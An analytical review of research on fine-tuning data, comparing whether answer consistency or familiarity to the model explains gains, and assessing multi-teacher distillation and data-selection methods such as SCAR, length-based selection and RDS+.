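The best evidence for consistency alone is the coding experiment in *SCAR*, where GPT-3.5's rewrites improved the model although average perplexity barely changed. Rewrites by Llama-2-70B helped just as much. Their average perplexity was slightly lower than the human answers' (1.81 versus 1.85) and the spread was slightly higher (0.36 versus 0.33), but the spread of their type-token ratio was half as large. So neither the average nor the spread of perplexity explains this gain well, while more uniform wording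 might. However, Li and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama-3-8B and trained CodeLlama-7B, so they may have missed a change in how familiar the answers were to the model being trained.

### What each explanation means for human labellers

Suppose three labellers write answers with average perplexities of 4, 6 and 8. A developer who keeps only the middle one makes the dataset more consistent but leaves its average at 6. This should improve the model if the gain comes from consistency, but not if it comes from familiarity. In the second case, the developer would have done better to keep the labeller who averages 4, and even a perfectly consistent team would be at a disadvantage to a machine whose answers average 2.5.

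Expertise may not remove this disadvantage. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), summaries by Qwen3-14B were better training data for small models of the same family than summaries by human experts or by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The paper suggests this may be partly because Qwen3-14B's summaries had lower perplexity under the small models. Training on the experts' summaries did the most damage to the largest of these models, which had eight billion parameters and was already good at the task.

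If familiarity explains the gain, labellers should also work differently. They could correct the model's own drafts instead of writing answers from scratch, and leave sound passages alone, as GPT-4 did for Ren and colleagues. This would preserve most of the model's wording, but the labellers would have to be good enough to spot its mistakes. GPT-4 often failed to correct the drafts.

A consistent house style can be used with one base model after another. But models differ in which writing is familiar to them, so answers fitted to one model may suit its replacement less well, and the developer might have to edit them again.

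## What happens when the answers come from several writers?

Researchers can use teacher models to test a mixed pool of writers without hiring anyone. They can send the same questions to four models, keep only the correct answers, and train one student model on a single teacher's answers and another on answers from all four. These experiments are the closest available test of a labeller pool because they change the number of writers directly.

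A model with fixed settings, though, writes in much the same way on the first question and the ten-thousandth, whereas a labeller may get tired, bored or better with practice. Researchers also decide how much each model contributes, while in projects like OpenAssistant a few volunteers wrote much of the text. But these experiments use only a handful of teachers, which may be more alike than people are, since developers train them on similar web text and sometimes on one another's outputs. Most of the experiments also concern long reasoning about problems with a checkable answer, not the open questions that people usually ask an assistant.

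### One teacher or four?

The most informative comparison is in *Merge-of-Thought Distillation* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 200 problems from each of two maths collections, BOBA and S1K, to four reasoning models that served as teachers. Three were Qwen models (QwQ, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B), and the fourth was DeepSeek-R1, from a different developer. Each teacher made 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers picked one correct solution at random, or dropped the problem for that teacher if every attempt failed.

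They then trained three Qwen3 students, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, on each teacher's solutions alone and on all the solutions together. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. The averages for single teachers are calculated from the published results.

| Student and problems | Before training | All four teachers | Best single teacher | Average single teacher | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
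|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BOBA | 71.5% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| 8B, S1K | 71.5% | 73.2% | 72.1% | 70.3% | 65.7% |
| 14B, BOBA | 74.6% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| 14B, S1K | 74.6% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| 30B, BOBA | 75.8% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 73.7% |
| 30B, S1K | 75.8% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 76.4% | 74.6% |

The smallest student did better with a mix of teachers than with the best single teacher, but the other two students did worse. Shen and colleagues guess that a larger student is already close to one of the teachers, so the other teachers' solutions mostly add noise.

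The best single teacher is a demanding standard because the researchers identified it from scores on the same test. A developer who hires one labeller instead of four doesn't know in advance which will turn out best, so the average across single teachers is a better guide to what a randomly chosen one would achieve. Compared with that average, mixing helped the two smaller students by 1.2 to 2.9 points and made almost no difference to the largest.

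Much of this advantage comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose solutions made every student worse when used alone. Its solutions make up about a quarter of the mixed data, yet all six students trained on the mixture improved. Compared with the average of the other three teachers, the mixture was about one point better for the smallest student, level for the middle one and about one point worse for the largest. DeepSeek-R1 is a capable model, but the way it reasons may harm the students. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that students trained on its solutions often get stuck in redundant lines of exploration.

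The mixed datasets were also up to four times larger. Every student trained for 250 steps of 64 examples, which is about 80 passes over 200 solutions but 20 over 800. With a single teacher, accuracy often peaked early and then declined, so fewer repeats may have helped the mixture. A fairer comparison would have used four solutions per problem from one teacher, and the researchers had already generated enough attempts to do this for most problems. Differences of about a point are also hard to trust because the two tests have only 60 problems between them.

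In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi report that they decided against mixing teachers when training a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. Mixing teachers across subjects such as maths and code produced a model with higher output entropy and lower scores than training on the best single teacher's answers did. The researchers had expected several teachers to make the data more diverse and the model more adaptable. They give no scores, but suspect that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted.

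The mixture formula predicts the higher entropy but not the lower scores. The comparison was again with the best teacher, so some of the drop in scores may simply come from replacing that teacher's answers with less suitable ones.

### Mixing with more care

If conflicts between teachers cause the harm, a training method that handles those conflicts should produce a better student from the same answers. Shen and colleagues trained four copies of the student for 50 steps, each on a different teacher's solutions. They then averaged the copies' parameters, used the result as the new starting point, and repeated the process for five rounds. The method beat plain mixing by 1.4 to 4.0 points in all six cases, and also beat the best single teacher every time.

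So the four teachers' solutions contained something useful that a model didn't learn from the plain mix. But the method also used about four times as many training steps in total. Averaging several copies of a model can improve it even when all were trained on the same data, so the gain may not come entirely from reducing conflict.

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, add a consistency term to the loss. Suppose that teacher k writes reasoning y_k for question x. After reading it, the student assigns a probability to each possible final answer, and P_a denotes these probabilities. The loss for teacher k is

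$$L_k = L_{\text{SFT},k} + \lambda \sum_{j \neq k} \alpha_j \, D\big(P_a(\cdot \mid x, y_k) \,\|\, P_a(\cdot \mid x, y_j)\big)$$

The first part is the usual SFT loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, α_j is the weight given to teacher j, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The total loss is the sum of the L_k, each multiplied by its teacher's weight.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the student gives the right one a probability of 90% after the first teacher's reasoning and 60% after the second's. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The term therefore pushes the student towards the same conclusion after either teacher's reasoning. It doesn't make the teachers' styles more alike, and the student still learns to reproduce each of them.

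The weights change from question to question. A teacher gets more weight if its reasoning raises the probability the student assigns to the correct answer, and if the student's representation of that reasoning is similar to its representations of the other teachers' reasoning. A teacher gets less weight if its text is unfamiliar to the student, measured by the student's average loss per token.

Cui and colleagues used four teachers and about 200 maths problems. Their smallest student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved from 50.4% to 56.2% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 54.0% for the method of averaging copies. Giving all four teachers equal weight, which is close to plain mixing, also improved the student, but it did consistently worse than the full method and its results varied more. It is hard to judge how much worse, because Cui and colleagues report this comparison only in a chart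 and a brief comment.

They also removed the three parts of the weighting one at a time. Without the penalty for unfamiliar text, scores fell by an average of 2.8% on maths and 8.6% on other subjects. This fits earlier evidence that similarity to the model's own writing matters, and suggests that mixed pools lead to lower scores partly because they include unfamiliar writers. They didn't report a test without the consistency term, so its contribution is unknown.

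*Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* proposes a third approach, which merges the teachers' explanations into one before training. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to be careful about simple mixing. It proves that when sources always reach the same answers but reason differently, learning from whatever mixture of reasoning is available can be as hard as a cryptographic problem, even though step-by-step reasoning from one source would make the task easy. Choosing what to collect as learning proceeds can avoid this difficulty. The proof concerns the hardest possible cases and doesn't establish that real teachers conflict this badly.

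### When reinforcement learning comes next

A dataset that looks worse after SFT may still be the better starting point for reinforcement learning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *TelecomGPT-R1*, where they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 67,427 telecommunications questions. For comparison, they made one version of the data with a single general-purpose teacher and another with no reasoning. The table shows accuracy on TeleMath, which tests telecom calculations, and TeleLogs, which tests diagnosis of 5G network faults.

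| Training answers | TeleMath after SFT | TeleLogs after SFT | TeleMath after reinforcement learning | TeleLogs after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 42.2% | 35.4% | not reported | not reported |
| One teacher | 72.0% | 59.0% | 65.2% | 72.9% |
| Several teachers | 68.0% | 42.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

After SFT, the model trained on a single teacher's answers scored higher than the one trained on several teachers' answers, by 4 points on TeleMath and 17 on TeleLogs. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the multi-teacher model was ahead by 9.8 points on TeleMath and 2.1 on TeleLogs.

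The two datasets differ in how the researchers produced the answers as well as in the number of teachers, so the comparison doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that the gap "attributes cleanly to teacher diversity". The single teacher used the same general approach for every kind of question. In the other dataset, the reasoning for mathematical questions came with Python code, which the researchers ran to check the results, and answers about faults followed a fixed sequence of calculations, rules and conclusion. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use the same comparison to isolate the effect of matching the method to the type of question, but it can't separate that effect from the effect of teacher diversity.

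Because of the fixed sequence, the several-teacher dataset may also have been the more uniform of the two on fault questions. If so, the TeleLogs result could even be evidence that consistency helps. To show whether diversity helped, the two datasets would have needed to use the same templates and checks and differ only in the number of teachers.

There is still a plausible way for varied training answers to help at this stage. The method made several attempts at each problem and ignored the problem if all of them passed or all failed, since there was nothing to learn from comparing them. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both passes and failures is

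$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a fail is over 99% when p is 0.5 but only about 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A model that has learned several ways to tackle a problem may pass on some attempts and fail on others, which gives reinforcement learning more differences in reward to learn from. Wang and colleagues instead think that the single teacher's answers taught a shallow format, while their own answers taught a structure of reasoning that the rewards could strengthen. They don't report how much the models' attempts varied, so neither explanation has direct support.

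It is also odd that the single-teacher model fell from 72.0% to 65.2% on TeleMath during a stage of training that rewards correct answers. The outcome also depended heavily on the algorithm. Another form of reinforcement learning, applied from the same several-teacher starting point, reached 76.0% on TeleMath but only 51.0% on TeleLogs. Changing the algorithm made a difference of 24 points on TeleLogs, compared with 2.1 from changing the dataset.

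### Varied answers from one writer

A dataset can contain several answers to each question even if one model wrote them all. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such datasets in *OpenMMReasoner*, using questions about images. They sampled one to eight answers per question from a teacher model, Qwen3-VL-235B, and kept those that passed checks for format and correctness. The student model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged 45.3% on three maths benchmarks before training.

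| Answers sampled per question | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 52.7% |
| 4 | 52.9% |
| 8 | 55.2% |

Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to more diverse answers, but the dataset also grew from roughly 59,000 examples to 583,000. Repeated sampling probably brought in harder questions as well, because the teacher had eight chances to get each one right. The experiment therefore can't show how much variety helped, only that any harm from having several different answers to the same question was smaller than the benefit of the extra data.

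The researchers had also standardised the layout of the reasoning because they worried that inconsistent formats would make training unstable. Since the answers shared a writer and a format, they varied mostly in how they solved the problem. A labeller pool with a strict template might produce something similar, although its members would still differ in wording and skill.

*Falcon-H1R* is more useful here because it contains both kinds of experiment. Chaabane and colleagues compared 4, 8 and 12 solutions per problem and found that 12 worked best, especially for hard problems. They also found that adding teachers hurt. In terms of the mixture formula, adding solutions gave the model more examples of one writer's range, while adding teachers introduced differences between writers. The extra solutions may have made the dataset larger, though, and the team gives no scores for the solutions comparison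 either.

Variety can be harmful even when it comes from one writer. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* started with 1,000 questions from S1K and used DeepSeek-R1 to reverse each one. If the original question asked for the kinetic energy of a gas molecule at a given temperature, the reverse might ask for the temperature at a given energy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for both directions, so there was still only one writer. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 chat models and averaged their scores on AIME, GPQA and a set of 500 maths problems.

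| Training data | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 forward | 25.9% | 42.6% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 reverse | 27.5% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| 500 forward and 500 reverse | 24.5% | 40.3% | not reported |
| 1,000 forward and 1,000 reverse | 23.1% | 31.5% | 53.6% |

The two smaller models did worse with both mixtures than with either direction alone. The 14-billion-parameter model, however, did better with the full mixture than with forward examples alone.

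The equal-sized comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of mixing. At seven billion parameters, the mixture of 500 examples in each direction scored 4.3 points below the midpoint of the two single-direction datasets' scores. At three billion it scored 2.2 points below, but this gap comes mainly from AIME, where one more correct answer raises the average by about a point. The mixture also covered only 500 original problems, since it paired each with its reverse, so its prompts were less diverse than those of the datasets it was compared with.

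Doubling the mixture lowered the 7B model's score on the 500 maths problems from 71.8% to 56.0%. The drop is hard to explain by inconsistency alone. If the model had only had too few examples of each kind, more of both should have helped.

The researchers also checked whether the trained models could tell the two directions apart. They compared the average log probability per token of the right answer to a question with that of the answer to its reversed version. After training on the mixture, the difference was only 0.05 to 0.1, which means tokens of the right answer were on average 5% to 11% more probable. The difference was clearer in models trained on one direction. The models trained on the mixture evidently had trouble telling from the question which kind of answer it needed. Such confusion would matter less if labellers differed only in style, because either style would be acceptable.

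### Nobody seems to have tested human writers

No published experiment appears to vary the number of people who write demonstrations while keeping dataset size and quality fixed. The closest comparison with human demonstrators is in robotics, where Mandlekar and colleagues found that demonstrations from one skilled operator and from two gave almost identical success rates.

Some studies do vary the number of people who label text. In *Improving Classification through Weak Supervision in Context-specific Conversational Agent Development* (2020), a classifier of toxic comments became noticeably more accurate as the number of annotators rose to eight, but improved little more with 16. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) varied the number of annotators from 6 to 82 on a dataset of emotions in online comments. Of the methods it compared for predicting how each person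 would label a text, one that used a token to identify the annotator did best overall.

These results don't carry over easily to written answers. When several people label the same comment, researchers can take a majority vote, so an extra annotator can correct someone else's mistake. Researchers can't combine written demonstrations this way before training.

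## Can a small, consistent set be picked out of a large mixed pool?

A developer whose demonstrations come from many writers may already have a few thousand answers that are alike, and finding them would be much cheaper than having a smaller team write new ones. Li and colleagues built SCAR to find such answers automatically. Most other selection methods use different criteria, such as quality, length or variety, so comparing them with SCAR gives some idea of what consistency adds.

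Comparing a selected subset with a random subset of the same size is more informative than comparing it with the whole pool, because a random subset might beat the whole pool too.

### How SCAR scores an answer

SCAR (Style Consistency-Aware Response Ranking) is a small neural network that scores each answer in a pool. The developer then trains on only the highest-scoring k%.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the network on triples like those in their controlled experiment: a human answer, GPT-3.5's "referenced" rewrite of it, and GPT-3.5's own "direct" answer. One version used 10,000 coding prompts from Stack Exchange, and the other used 5,000 Dolly prompts and the 1,000 in LIMA.

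The experiment had found that direct answers were the most consistent and human answers the least, so the researchers trained the network to score them in that order. If R(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the ranking loss for one prompt is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{(a,b)} \max\big(0,\; \alpha - R(x, y_a) + R(x, y_b)\big)$$

The sum covers three pairs: direct and referenced, referenced and human, and direct and human. In each pair, the first answer, a, should score higher than the second, b. A pair stops adding to the loss once the gap between its scores reaches the margin α. Suppose α is 1 and the network scores the direct answer 2.0, the referenced answer 1.5 and the human answer 0.2. The human answer is far enough below the other two, but the direct and referenced answers are only 0.5 apart. That pair adds 0.5 to the loss, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

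A quality threshold stops the network from learning to reward bad answers in a uniform style. GPT-3.5 graded the answers for helpfulness and correctness, and a pair counted only if the average grade of its two answers was above the threshold. The researchers trained SCAR on the weaker answers of Llama-2-13B and used it to pick an eighth of a human-written coding pool. A model trained on the selected answers had an average pass@1 of 29.2% with the threshold and 28.0% without it. The threshold made little difference when SCAR was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5.

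The network represents the two parts of style separately. A pretrained encoder first turns each token into a list of numbers. The network represents linguistic form by taking the largest value at each position in these lists across the answer's tokens, without using the prompt. It represents instructional surprisal by combining a summary of the prompt with a summary of the answer, because whether content is surprising depends on the prompt.

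An extra loss term helps keep the representations of form and content separate. A referenced answer should share its form with the direct answer and its content with the human answer. The term therefore penalises the network unless the referenced answer is closer in form to the direct answer than to the human answer, and the human answer is closer in content to the referenced answer than to the direct answer.

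On new prompts, the network put all three versions in the right order 98% of the time for code but only 65% for open questions. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

SCAR scores each answer in a pool separately, by how much it resembles GPT-3.5's writing. It doesn't compare the answers with one another, so the top answers are alike only because they all resemble the same model's writing. If a labeller wrote 1,000 good answers in their own terse style, SCAR could reject all of them, even though they would make a very consistent dataset. SCAR therefore selects for one particular style, and perhaps for answers that the model being trained was already likely to produce.

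### Selecting from answers written by people

Li and colleagues tested SCAR on two pools written by people, which resemble a labeller pool most closely. One consisted of 10,000 Dolly answers that they had not used to train the selector. For comparison, they put together a second pool of 10,000 answers to open questions, all by GPT-3.5 but from four sources that used different prompts or methods. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on part of each pool and measured its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4. These are the win rates when they kept 1,000 answers:

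| Selection method | Dolly (written by people) | Mixed pool (written by GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 10,000 answers) | 2.34% | 3.64% |
| SCAR | 2.67% | 6.61% |
| Lowest perplexity | 2.51% | 4.54% |
| Random | 2.13% | 2.38% |
| Varied prompts | 2.03% | 3.02% |
| Highest quality grades | 1.96% | 4.78% |
| Longest answers | 1.27% | 6.61% |

SCAR nearly doubled the win rate on the machine-written pool, but on Dolly it raised the rate only from 2.34% to 2.67%. That is equivalent to about eight more wins in 2,500 comparisons, which could be chance. SCAR beat random selection from Dolly at all three sizes tested, so it probably helps a little. But keeping the answers with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, trailing SCAR by the equivalent of four wins.

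Selection made the Dolly answers more alike in some ways, with little change in their measured quality. The spread of the type-token ratio fell from 30.96 for the whole pool to 23.73 for the best-scoring tenth, but sentence length and the use of layout features such as bullet points varied more in the selected answers. Helpfulness rose from 3.95 to 3.98 and correctness from 3.91 to 3.99.

Even the selected tenth of Dolly was not very uniform. Its spread of 23.73 is still above the 20.49 for LIMA's human answers, although Dolly's answers are shorter, which may inflate the figure. In the machine-written pool, the same procedure cut the spread from 30.04 to 14.83. The Dolly selection probably stayed more varied because few of the employees who wrote Dolly wrote like GPT-3.5, so there were few such answers to select.

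The selected Dolly answers were also more familiar to the model. Their average perplexity was 3.93, compared with 5.23 for the whole pool. Measured from 1, the lowest possible value, the average fell by 31%, and the spread fell by 33%, from 3.26 to 2.18. The spreads given elsewhere in the paper are much larger, at 65.70 for the pool and 39.58 for the selected answers, perhaps because they include extreme values. As in the controlled experiment, consistency and familiarity rose together, so either could explain the small gain.

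The other human-written pool contained 20,000 coding answers from Stack Exchange. The researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B and averaged pass@1 and pass@10 over four programming languages. The averages below are calculated from their detailed results. Training on the whole pool gave an average of 39.5%.

| Share of the pool kept | SCAR | Random | Longest answers | Highest quality grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
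| 50% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 38.8% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 38.0% |
| 12.5% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 36.7% | 35.6% |

A developer could use SCAR to discard half or even three quarters of this pool and lose almost nothing, saving computing time. But training on the selected answers raised the score by at most 0.3 points over training on the whole pool. If the variety among thousands of Stack Exchange users seriously hurt training, removing much of it should have helped more.

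On coding, there is little sign that SCAR helps more when the writers are more varied, though it should have less to offer when a pool is already uniform. Li and colleagues report that when GPT-3.5 had written all the coding answers in a pool, SCAR's advantage over other methods was typically only 1 to 3 points, which they attribute to the lack of variation in style. But SCAR's advantage over random selection from the Stack Exchange pool was no larger, at 1.0 to 1.7 points.

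### The headline results for OLMo and StarCoder

SCAR's most striking results come from pools that other developers had used to train finished models. OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a win rate of 3.86% after training on 320,000 examples drawn from many existing datasets. Li and colleagues instead trained it on examples that SCAR selected from that pool.

| Model and measure | Full dataset | 10,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 2,500 examples |
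|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, win rate | 3.86% (320,000) | 5.37% | 5.64% | 4.08% |
| StarCoder-15.5B, average of pass@1 and pass@10 | 37.85% (13,000) | 39.69% | 40.09% | 40.14% |

OLMo did best with 5,000 examples, less than 2% of the original data. StarCoder, a model for programming, did best with 2,500, about a fifth of its data. StarCoder's data is more relevant to labeller pools, because the researchers describe it as scraped from many individual authors.

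These comparisons are weaker than they look. For the full datasets, the researchers used models released by the original developers, so the training settings may have differed as well as the data. They also report no results for random subsets of 5,000 or 2,500 examples, which might have beaten the full datasets too. OLMo's gain didn't extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where its score fell from 38.6% to about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

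### Choosing by quality or length

Earlier selection methods did not select for consistency. *AlpaGasus* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 grade all of Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 1 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on this subset outperformed one trained on the full dataset. One model wrote every answer in Alpaca, so differences between writers can't explain the improvement. The result is evidence that removing bad answers helps.

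Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested an even simpler rule, keeping only the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on them. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat one trained on the 1,000 answers with the highest quality grades. It also won 46.3% of comparisons with a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. The rule requires only counting tokens, whereas LIMA's data took a lot of manual selection and writing.

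GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest answers a quality grade of only 3.5, so selecting by length did not simply pick the answers it rated most highly. The judge's preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the result either, because the models trained on LIMA and on the longest Alpaca answers wrote answers of similar length. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues told human evaluators to disregard length, and they preferred the model trained on the longest answers to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. The rule worked less well with the larger Llama-2-13B, where it did not beat LIMA.

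In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) reached the same rule from Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis. If the model already has its knowledge, a demonstration that Paris is the capital of France teaches it little, but one with phrases such as "first of all" or a numbered list may teach it more. The best dataset would therefore contain the answers that most resemble helpful human conversation. Shen had no direct way to measure this resemblance and used length instead, reasoning that a longer answer usually has more helpful detail. The experiments therefore test the idea about human-like style only indirectly.

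### Why length may stand in for style

Answer length can act as a measure of style because different sources produce answers of different lengths. One of the four sources in Li and colleagues' machine-written pool was Evol-Instruct, a method that has a model rewrite prompts to make them harder, and its answers are consistently longer than the others. Choosing the longest answers therefore mostly meant choosing Evol-Instruct, which made the dataset's style more uniform. This rule matched SCAR's win rate of 6.61% without measuring style directly. Evol-Instruct may also have better prompts or answers, so the result doesn't show that uniformity caused the gain.

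Selecting the longest answers also narrows the range of tasks. In Shen's analysis, four verbs ("write", "generate", "create" and "compose") made up 70% of the main verbs in the prompts with the longest Alpaca answers. Answers to such prompts are likely to share a format, whoever writes them. The selection also excludes one-word classifications, which would teach a model to answer abruptly.

Long answers may also be better training data regardless of how similar they are to one another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can't memorise them as easily and so has to learn their style. A long answer also gives the model more examples of how to connect sentences, organise points and stay on the subject.

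The two studies that used Dolly disagree about length. Shen trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers and compared it with a model trained on all 15,000, using GPT-4 as the judge. The results are winning scores, where

$$\text{winning score} = 1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

so a score above 1 means more wins than losses. The longest answers scored 1.14 against the full dataset and 1.28 against a random 1,000. In Li and colleagues' test, by contrast, the longest 1,000 Dolly answers produced a win rate of 1.27%, well below the 2.13% for a random 1,000.

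The correction for length probably explains much of this disagreement. Li and colleagues used a length-controlled win rate, and Shen did not. Shen did check for length bias. In a sample of 50 wins, only 4 went to a worse answer because it had more detail, and telling GPT-4 to ignore length left 94% of its verdicts unchanged. But both checks used Alpaca, not Dolly, and GPT-4 may not have fully followed the instruction. The two studies also used different base models and judges.

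Another reason to expect selection by length to work less well on answers written by people is that their long answers may have less in common. Long answers in a machine-written pool tend to come from a particular source or kind of prompt, whereas those in Dolly come from any employee who wrote at length, and one employee's may look little like another's. Selecting by length may therefore produce a consistent style only when the pool has few writers.

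### Choosing answers that help with other answers

Han and Huang (April 2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, select examples by how much they help a model with related tasks when placed in its prompt. A model can pick up what to do from such an example without further training, which is called in-context learning. They reason that an example that helps in this way should also be good to train on.

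For each candidate example, the method finds other examples with similar prompts, sorts them into groups by meaning and takes the most complex one from each group. These are the probes. It then measures the difficulty of each probe, with and without the candidate in the prompt. Difficulty here is a ratio,

$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

where PPL is perplexity. A ratio close to 1 means that the prompt hardly helps the model to predict the answer. Suppose a probe's ratio is 0.8 on its own and 0.7 when the model sees the candidate first. The candidate's influence on that probe is then 0.1.

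The method gives more weight to probes that are less similar to the candidate, since helping with a near-copy proves little. If the cosine similarity between the prompts is 0.6, the weight is (1 − 0.6)/2, or 0.2, and the probe contributes 0.02. The candidate's final score is the average contribution of its probes. The method then takes candidates in order of score, skipping any whose prompt is too similar to one already chosen.

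This could favour a consistent style without measuring it. An example in the pool's most common style shows the model what the other answers look like, which makes them easier to predict. An example in an unusual style would help less, even if it was correct. The rule against similar prompts keeps the range of tasks wide. If this interpretation is right, the method selects varied prompts with fairly uniform answers, much as Zhou and colleagues tried to do by hand. Han and Huang don't test this interpretation, and they mention SCAR but don't compare their method with it.

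The experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 10% of each of two datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. The selected tenth beat the full dataset in all four cases, with winning scores between 1.17 and 1.31. But four rival methods also beat the full dataset every time. The strongest of them kept the examples with the highest difficulty ratio and scored within 0.02 of the new method. The main experiments did not test a random subset, so part of the gain may come from using less data. Language models wrote the answers in both datasets, so the results are again only indirectly relevant to labellers.

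### Selecting from millions of examples

Researchers usually test selection methods on pools of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, but developers may have millions. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples and on a random sample of 200,000 from it. For each of seven tasks, the researchers used every method to pick 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each selection. The table shows average scores over the seven tasks.

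| Method | Examples it picks | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | Similar to the task, by the model's own representations | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | Estimated to improve the task most | 44.2 | not run |
| Embedding (NV) | Similar to the task, by a separate model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, balanced | Equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Embedding (GTR) | Similar to the task, by a separate model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
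| Random | Any | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | Moderately surprising | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | Those whose prompts help least | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | Most surprising | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Three of the seven non-random methods did worse than both random ones on both pools. Of the six that Ivison and colleagues could compare across pools, four got worse when they had more data to choose from. The seventh, LESS, needed too much compute to run on the larger pool. A larger pool contains more good examples but also more odd ones, and a method that selects extreme values will pick those. Choosing the most surprising examples was the worst method by a wide margin, as the familiarity explanation would predict.

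RDS+ (a version of representation-based data similarity) had the highest average on both pools. It needs some example questions and answers of the kind the developer cares about, usually between tens and hundreds. It runs each of these, and each example in the pool, through a pretrained model and takes the numbers in the model's last hidden layer for every token. A weighted average of these, with weights that depend on the token's position, gives one vector for the whole example. The similarity between a pool example with vector u and a target example with vector v is the cosine of the angle between them:

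$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The method then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the most similar pool example that is still available, until it has selected 10,000. This keeps the dataset from filling up with near-copies of one typical target.

RDS+ selects examples for their relevance to a target task. Such examples may well share a format, so the selected data may be more uniform than the pool, but the researchers didn't measure this. Much of the gain came from finding the right subject matter. On GSM8K, the school maths test, the score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 with the larger pool, and the selected data contained extra step-by-step reasoning.

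RDS+ also worked when a single dataset had to serve all seven tasks. With 326,000 examples, it averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for Tülu 2, a mixture people built by hand from the same sources. But its results depend heavily on the choice of target examples. In a second experiment with a newer pool and Llama 3.1, RDS+ averaged 76.1 when it used examples of the test tasks as targets and 67.3 when it used hard chat questions. Balanced random selection averaged 74.7.

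SCAR was not among the nine methods. Computing time would not have been an obstacle, since SCAR takes about 1.8 minutes to select from 10,000 answers on one GPU. At that rate, selecting from 5.8 million would take about 17 hours. The closest substitute for such a test is Li and colleagues' own OLMo experiment, which used the 320,000-example Tülu 2 mixture but had no random subset for comparison.

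Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) stated their conclusion in the subtitle of *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, "Random Selection is Almost All You Need". They tested six methods that need no outside model to grade the data. SCAR was not among them either. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT. Each method picked 10,000 examples for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and the researchers repeated random selection five times.

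No method was significantly better than random selection for either model or pool. The statistical test pooled scores from very different tasks, so a gain of a point or two would be hard to detect. The five random draws are more informative. For Qwen2 on OpenHermes, their averages ranged from 57.0 to 59.3, so a method tested once against one random draw could appear two points better or worse by luck. Only two of the six methods beat the best of the five draws by more than half a point, and only for Qwen2 on the ChatGPT conversations.

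Xia and colleagues think random selection does well because it preserves the variety of the pool. Methods that aimed for variety generally did better than those that scored examples one at a time. When the researchers grouped the data by topic and applied the scoring methods within each group, six of eight results improved, the largest from 47.6 to 52.5.

Choosing long examples within each group did better still for Llama-3-8B. The model averaged 56.2 when trained on examples from OpenHermes and 55.5 when trained on the ChatGPT conversations, compared with 53.0 and 53.4 for the average random draw. Length made no clear difference for Qwen2. These tests included maths, code and factual questions with checkable answers, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the gain.

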